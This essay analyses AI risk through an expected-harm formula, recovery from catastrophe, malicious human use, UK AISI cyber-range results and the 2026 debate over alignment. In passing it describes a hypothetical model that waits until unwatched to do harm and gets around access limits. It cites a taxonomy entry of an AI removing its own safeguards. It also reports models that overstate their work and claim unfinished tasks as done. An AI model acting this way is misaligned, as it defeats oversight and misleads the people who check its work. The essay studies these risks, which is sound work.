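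In *AI Systems of Concern* (2023), Matteucci, Avin and colleagues use the name "Property X" for a cluster of traits they consider dangerous in themselves: acting like an agent, planning far ahead and understanding what gives one power over events. They rated several systems by their own judgement. ChatGPT, which mostly answered questions at the time, got "low/medium". Gato, a much smaller DeepMind model that could play video games and control a robot arm, got "high". On these ratings, a less capable system can have more of Property X than a more capable one.

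Matteucci and colleagues compare the problem to electricity and climate change. Capability corresponds to the total amount of power generated, and Property X to the carbon emitted in generating it. A country harms the climate only when it produces a lot of power by dirty means, so it can build wind farms instead of using less power. Similarly, developers could build very capable systems that don't pursue plans of their own, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Matteucci and colleagues thought such systems could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI, but they also expected commercial and military competition to favour agents, and that second prediction has been largely accurate.

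### A formula for expected harm

Matteucci and colleagues borrow a standard way of dividing up risk. The hazard is whatever is dangerous about the system itself, the exposure is how much it can reach, and the vulnerability is how badly prepared people are to deal with it. A simple formula puts similar ideas into numbers:

expected harm = tasks × rate of harmful action × share not stopped × damage per case

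The number of tasks depends on how many copies of a model are running and how much work people give them. The rate of harmful actions depends on the model's objectives and on what its users want. Oversight determines the share of those actions that nobody stops in time. The damage per case depends mostly on what the model has access to and how easily people can repair the harm.

The figures in this table are invented. Damage is in arbitrary units, with 1 being the damage from a typical failure of Model A.

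| | Tasks | Rate of harmful action | Share not stopped | Damage per case | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| Model B | 5,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 10 | 400 |
| Model B with less access | 5,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 40 |

Model B acts harmfully a tenth as often per task as Model A but does eight times as much harm in total. It does five times as many tasks, people catch a smaller share of its harmful actions, and each one they miss does ten times the damage. These figures illustrate Anthropic's mountain guide analogy. To match Model A's total through better behaviour alone, Model B would have to act harmfully only once in 800,000 tasks. Restricting Model B's access brings its total harm below Model A's without retraining.

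The formula has no separate term for malevolence, because a blackout does the same harm whether or not it was intended. But malevolence could affect every term except the number of tasks. Suppose Model B with full access acted harmfully just as rarely as before, but on purpose. It might wait until nobody was watching, which would raise the share not stopped to 1, and until it could do five times as much damage. Its expected harm would then be 2,500 instead of 400, a difference that counting how often it misbehaves would not reveal.

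Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying general properties such as autonomy and persistence, because the product is zero if any one of them is zero, yet a system with no autonomy can still do harm. The formula avoids this problem because its terms are counts and averages, and a model does no harm if it does no tasks or if every harmful action it takes is stopped.

### Copies, and whether people can recover

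A thousand small accidents and one enormous accident count equally in an average if they do the same total damage. This matters for AI because one trained model can run as thousands of copies, all with the same flaws.

Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year that their system for ordering medicines fails. If the systems fail independently, about one hospital a year has a failure and borrows supplies from its neighbours. If all the hospitals use the same model and a single flaw would disable it everywhere, the average is still one failure per year, but nothing happens in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year all 100 systems fail at once, and the hospitals have nobody to borrow from.

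Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat recovery separately. They consider three kinds of permanent loss: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and the lasting loss of people's influence over their own future. For cases that involve a catastrophe,

probability of permanent loss = *p* × (1 − *Q*)

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three kinds of loss if it happens. If *p* were 2% and *Q* were 95%, the result would be 0.1%. They give no estimates of their own, and say that they are offering a way to keep the accounts and not a forecast.

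They warn that a good safety measure can make the remaining catastrophes look worse. In the example, 1.9 percentage points of the 2% are recoverable and 0.1 are not. If a new safeguard reduces the recoverable part to 0.4 points and the permanent part to 0.08, *Q* falls from 95% to about 83%, even though both risks are lower.

Recovery also depends on having another way to do the work. A hospital may have the legal right to turn off its ordering system but be unable to do so because nobody remembers how to order medicines by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki think people could lose their influence gradually in this way, without any catastrophe. The expected-harm formula would not include this loss, because each task might go well.

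### When the ill will belongs to people

So far, harm from AI has come mainly from error or indifference. Deliberate malevolence is easier to find in the people who build and use AI than in the systems themselves.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts the ways that a system could become dangerous by cause and by whether it happens before or after people put the system to use. His examples range from the ordinary to the very strange:

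| Cause | Before use | After use |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a weapon, or a saboteur alters the code | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer |
| By mistake | Designers give it goals that conflict with human values | It misunderstands a spoken command |
| Surroundings | People run a program received in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a crucial bit of memory |
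| By itself | It develops its own goals while improving itself | It removes its own safeguards because it regards them as errors |

Yampolskiy thinks the familiar scenario of a self-aware machine that rebels is probably the least likely route to dangerous AI. He considers deliberate design the most dangerous route, because someone who wants a harmful system can build in every other kind of fault on purpose. He adds that a common argument for dismissing AI risk, that the feared side effects may never appear, doesn't apply when the system's maker intends the harm.

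That argument is sound, but it shows only that deliberate design could be the worst case, not that it is the most common. Yampolskiy also writes that risk rises with a system's intelligence, and that something like sociopathy is likely to appear in artificial minds. He supports the second claim mainly by analogy with human mental illness, which is weak evidence because people and machines get their motives so differently.

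In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) list groups that might want a malevolent AI, including armies, governments, criminals, doomsday cults, companies trying to destroy their competitors, and unscrupulous safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding. They count a system as unfriendly even if it is only neutral towards human needs, so their definition covers more than malevolence.

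Pistono and Yampolskiy also describe how careless developers could produce a dangerous system without meaning to. The developers might connect it to the internet without testing it, give it goals that nobody has checked, or put it in charge of power stations and financial markets. Deliberate misuse would be easier if no board of experts reviewed the project or if outsiders couldn't inspect the code. None of this requires the system to be particularly intelligent. The researchers acknowledge that publishing the code helps people find flaws but also gives criminals a system they could convert to harmful use.

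People already use AI maliciously. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had banned accounts over attempts to automate malicious software. Google had found malware that used AI to adapt during an attack, and other researchers had found a strain of ransomware that relied on an OpenAI model. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These cases don't show how much damage AI adds, since criminals used malware and ransomware before they had AI.

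Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of forecasts of AI doom, makes a similar point. It expresses doubt that AI is close to acting on its own motives, but notes that governments and criminals can do terrible damage with software that isn't autonomous. The LessWrong post *loss of alignment is not the high order bit for ai risk* predicts that AI will become capable of serious deliberate harm well before it can do serious harm through misalignment, and argues that people invest too little in preventing deliberate harm.

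If that is right, AI will be involved in more malicious acts as it becomes more capable, even if no model ever has a malicious aim. The malice would come from the people using it. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung pointed out, making models more obedient could add to the problem.

### Why capability might still dominate

Capability can change several of the other factors in the table of expected harm at once, although the table makes it look like just one of several factors that people could set separately.

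People give a more capable model more work and more access. If a new model does three times as many tasks and can do three times as much damage in each, it must misbehave one ninth as often per task for expected harm to stay the same. A more capable model may also be better at escaping notice, which would raise the share of misbehavior that isn't stopped. Matteucci and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a system that seeks power tries to become more capable, and greater capability gives it a better picture of the world, which may make it better at seeking power.

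The table assumes that the limit on Model B's access always holds. If Model B instead gets around the limit in a fifth of the harmful cases and does the full 10 units of damage in those, the average damage becomes 2.8, and expected harm rises from 40 to 112, more than twice Model A's. A model too weak to get around the limit would not have this problem, so the value of a safeguard depends on the capability of the system it restricts.

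The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a more general version of this argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large share of humanity. He argues that a large difference in power between an AI and people could magnify even a slight misalignment.

He draws an analogy with companies. Society wants companies to provide useful things, but it gives them a goal that is easier to measure, which is roughly to make a profit within the law. The two goals mostly agree. Where they differ, the difference may be the same for a corner shop and a large corporation, but the shop can do little harm, while the corporation can find loopholes, pollute and pay the fine, or lobby for a change in the law.

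Bengio also considers deliberate misuse a serious risk. Once a recipe for a very dangerous system is widely available, one or a few people who want to kill on a huge scale might be able to do so. He notes that such people have always existed but have rarely had the means.

### A test that was supposed to last

The best recent evidence that more capable systems can do more harm comes from simulated cyberattacks. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on "The Last Ones", a network the institute had simulated. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. However, the network was small and weakly defended.

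UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The designers planted no route into the network, so a model had to find one itself. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

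| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

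Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also lists important limits of the test. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no person or AI was defending the network. One of Windows' main protections was also off, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

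Those limits make the result a poor estimate of how often a real attack would succeed. They weaken the comparison between the models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In the formula's terms, damage per case can jump when a model crosses a threshold. A company that based its plans on the older model's failures would have badly underestimated the newer ones.

Other tests show large but less abrupt gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate in tests on real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. Zero Energy may exaggerate the jump because a model gets full credit only for completing the whole attack. If an attack has 20 steps and a model's chance of success at each rises from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing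 the attack rises from about 1% to 82%.

Developers can't easily leave out skill at cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI thinks this skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. A company trying to make its model better at programming may therefore also make it better at cyberattacks.

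Safeguards have also improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. The public is safer only if a successful request to the newer model does less than about five times as much damage. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company noticed and closed the account.

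### Can a mostly well-behaved model carry most of the risk?

If Bengio is right, the greatest danger might come from powerful models that behave well nearly all the time rather than from weaker models that behave badly. That makes it important to know whether today's good behaviour is reassuring, which researchers disagreed about throughout 2026.

Some people have become much less worried about AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, and he expects progress to stay smooth enough that no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50%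 to 5–8%.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that on long and difficult tasks, models often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and say they have finished when they haven't. This is nothing like malevolence, and a user can usually repair the damage by checking the work. It would be more serious if a developer relied on such a model to check whether its successor was safe, and the model produced a sloppy report that looked thorough.

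In November 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI said that superintelligence built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) contrasts this with LeCun's view that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown. LeCun worries more about a few companies or governments controlling the AI that people rely on for information. In Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu likewise sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better.

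Much of this disagreement is about whether people could recover from a failure. As long as they can, a model that fails less often is a real improvement, and Garriga-Alonso's optimism is reasonable. If a single failure could be permanent, even a very low failure rate might be too high. If each task carried a one-in-a-billion chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one would be about 0.5% over 5 million tasks and more than 99% over 5 billion. Present models are far from having shown that they could cause a permanent catastrophe by themselves, so this argument applies mainly to later models. But if a system ever could, its capability would matter more than almost anything else about it, including whether it usually wished people well.

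### The same skills in defence

Capability also helps the people trying to prevent harm, because a model that can find a way into a network can show it to the owner before an attacker uses it. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which British government staff used frontier models to search public government code for unknown flaws and fix them. It warns that a high score in a simulation doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real weaknesses.

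The technologist Ramez Naam thinks this is a reason to spread AI widely. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues that defenders need broad access to AI to secure their own systems, and that many competing AIs could check one another. He would reconsider if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction, so he too accepts that capability could eventually outweigh his arguments for wide access.

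Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on timing. A defender can repair a flaw permanently, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and a hospital may take months to replace old software. Defenders get a head start if companies restrict their best models at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it may be short. In 2025 UK AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were six to ten months behind the best models, and it later measured smaller gaps. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

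More capable models can also help with alignment research, including by checking other models, as in Anthropic's audits and METR's investigation. But a stronger model is better for these checks only if people have good reason to trust it.

Some protections work regardless of an AI system's capabilities or goals. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* describes AI as an amplifier of risks that society already neglects. It cites a 2019 report estimating that adequate pandemic preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, an amount that governments largely failed to spend. Stocks of protective equipment would save lives whether a new disease came from a bat, a terrorist or a badly instructed AI. Likewise, a hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from an attack by either a person or an AI.
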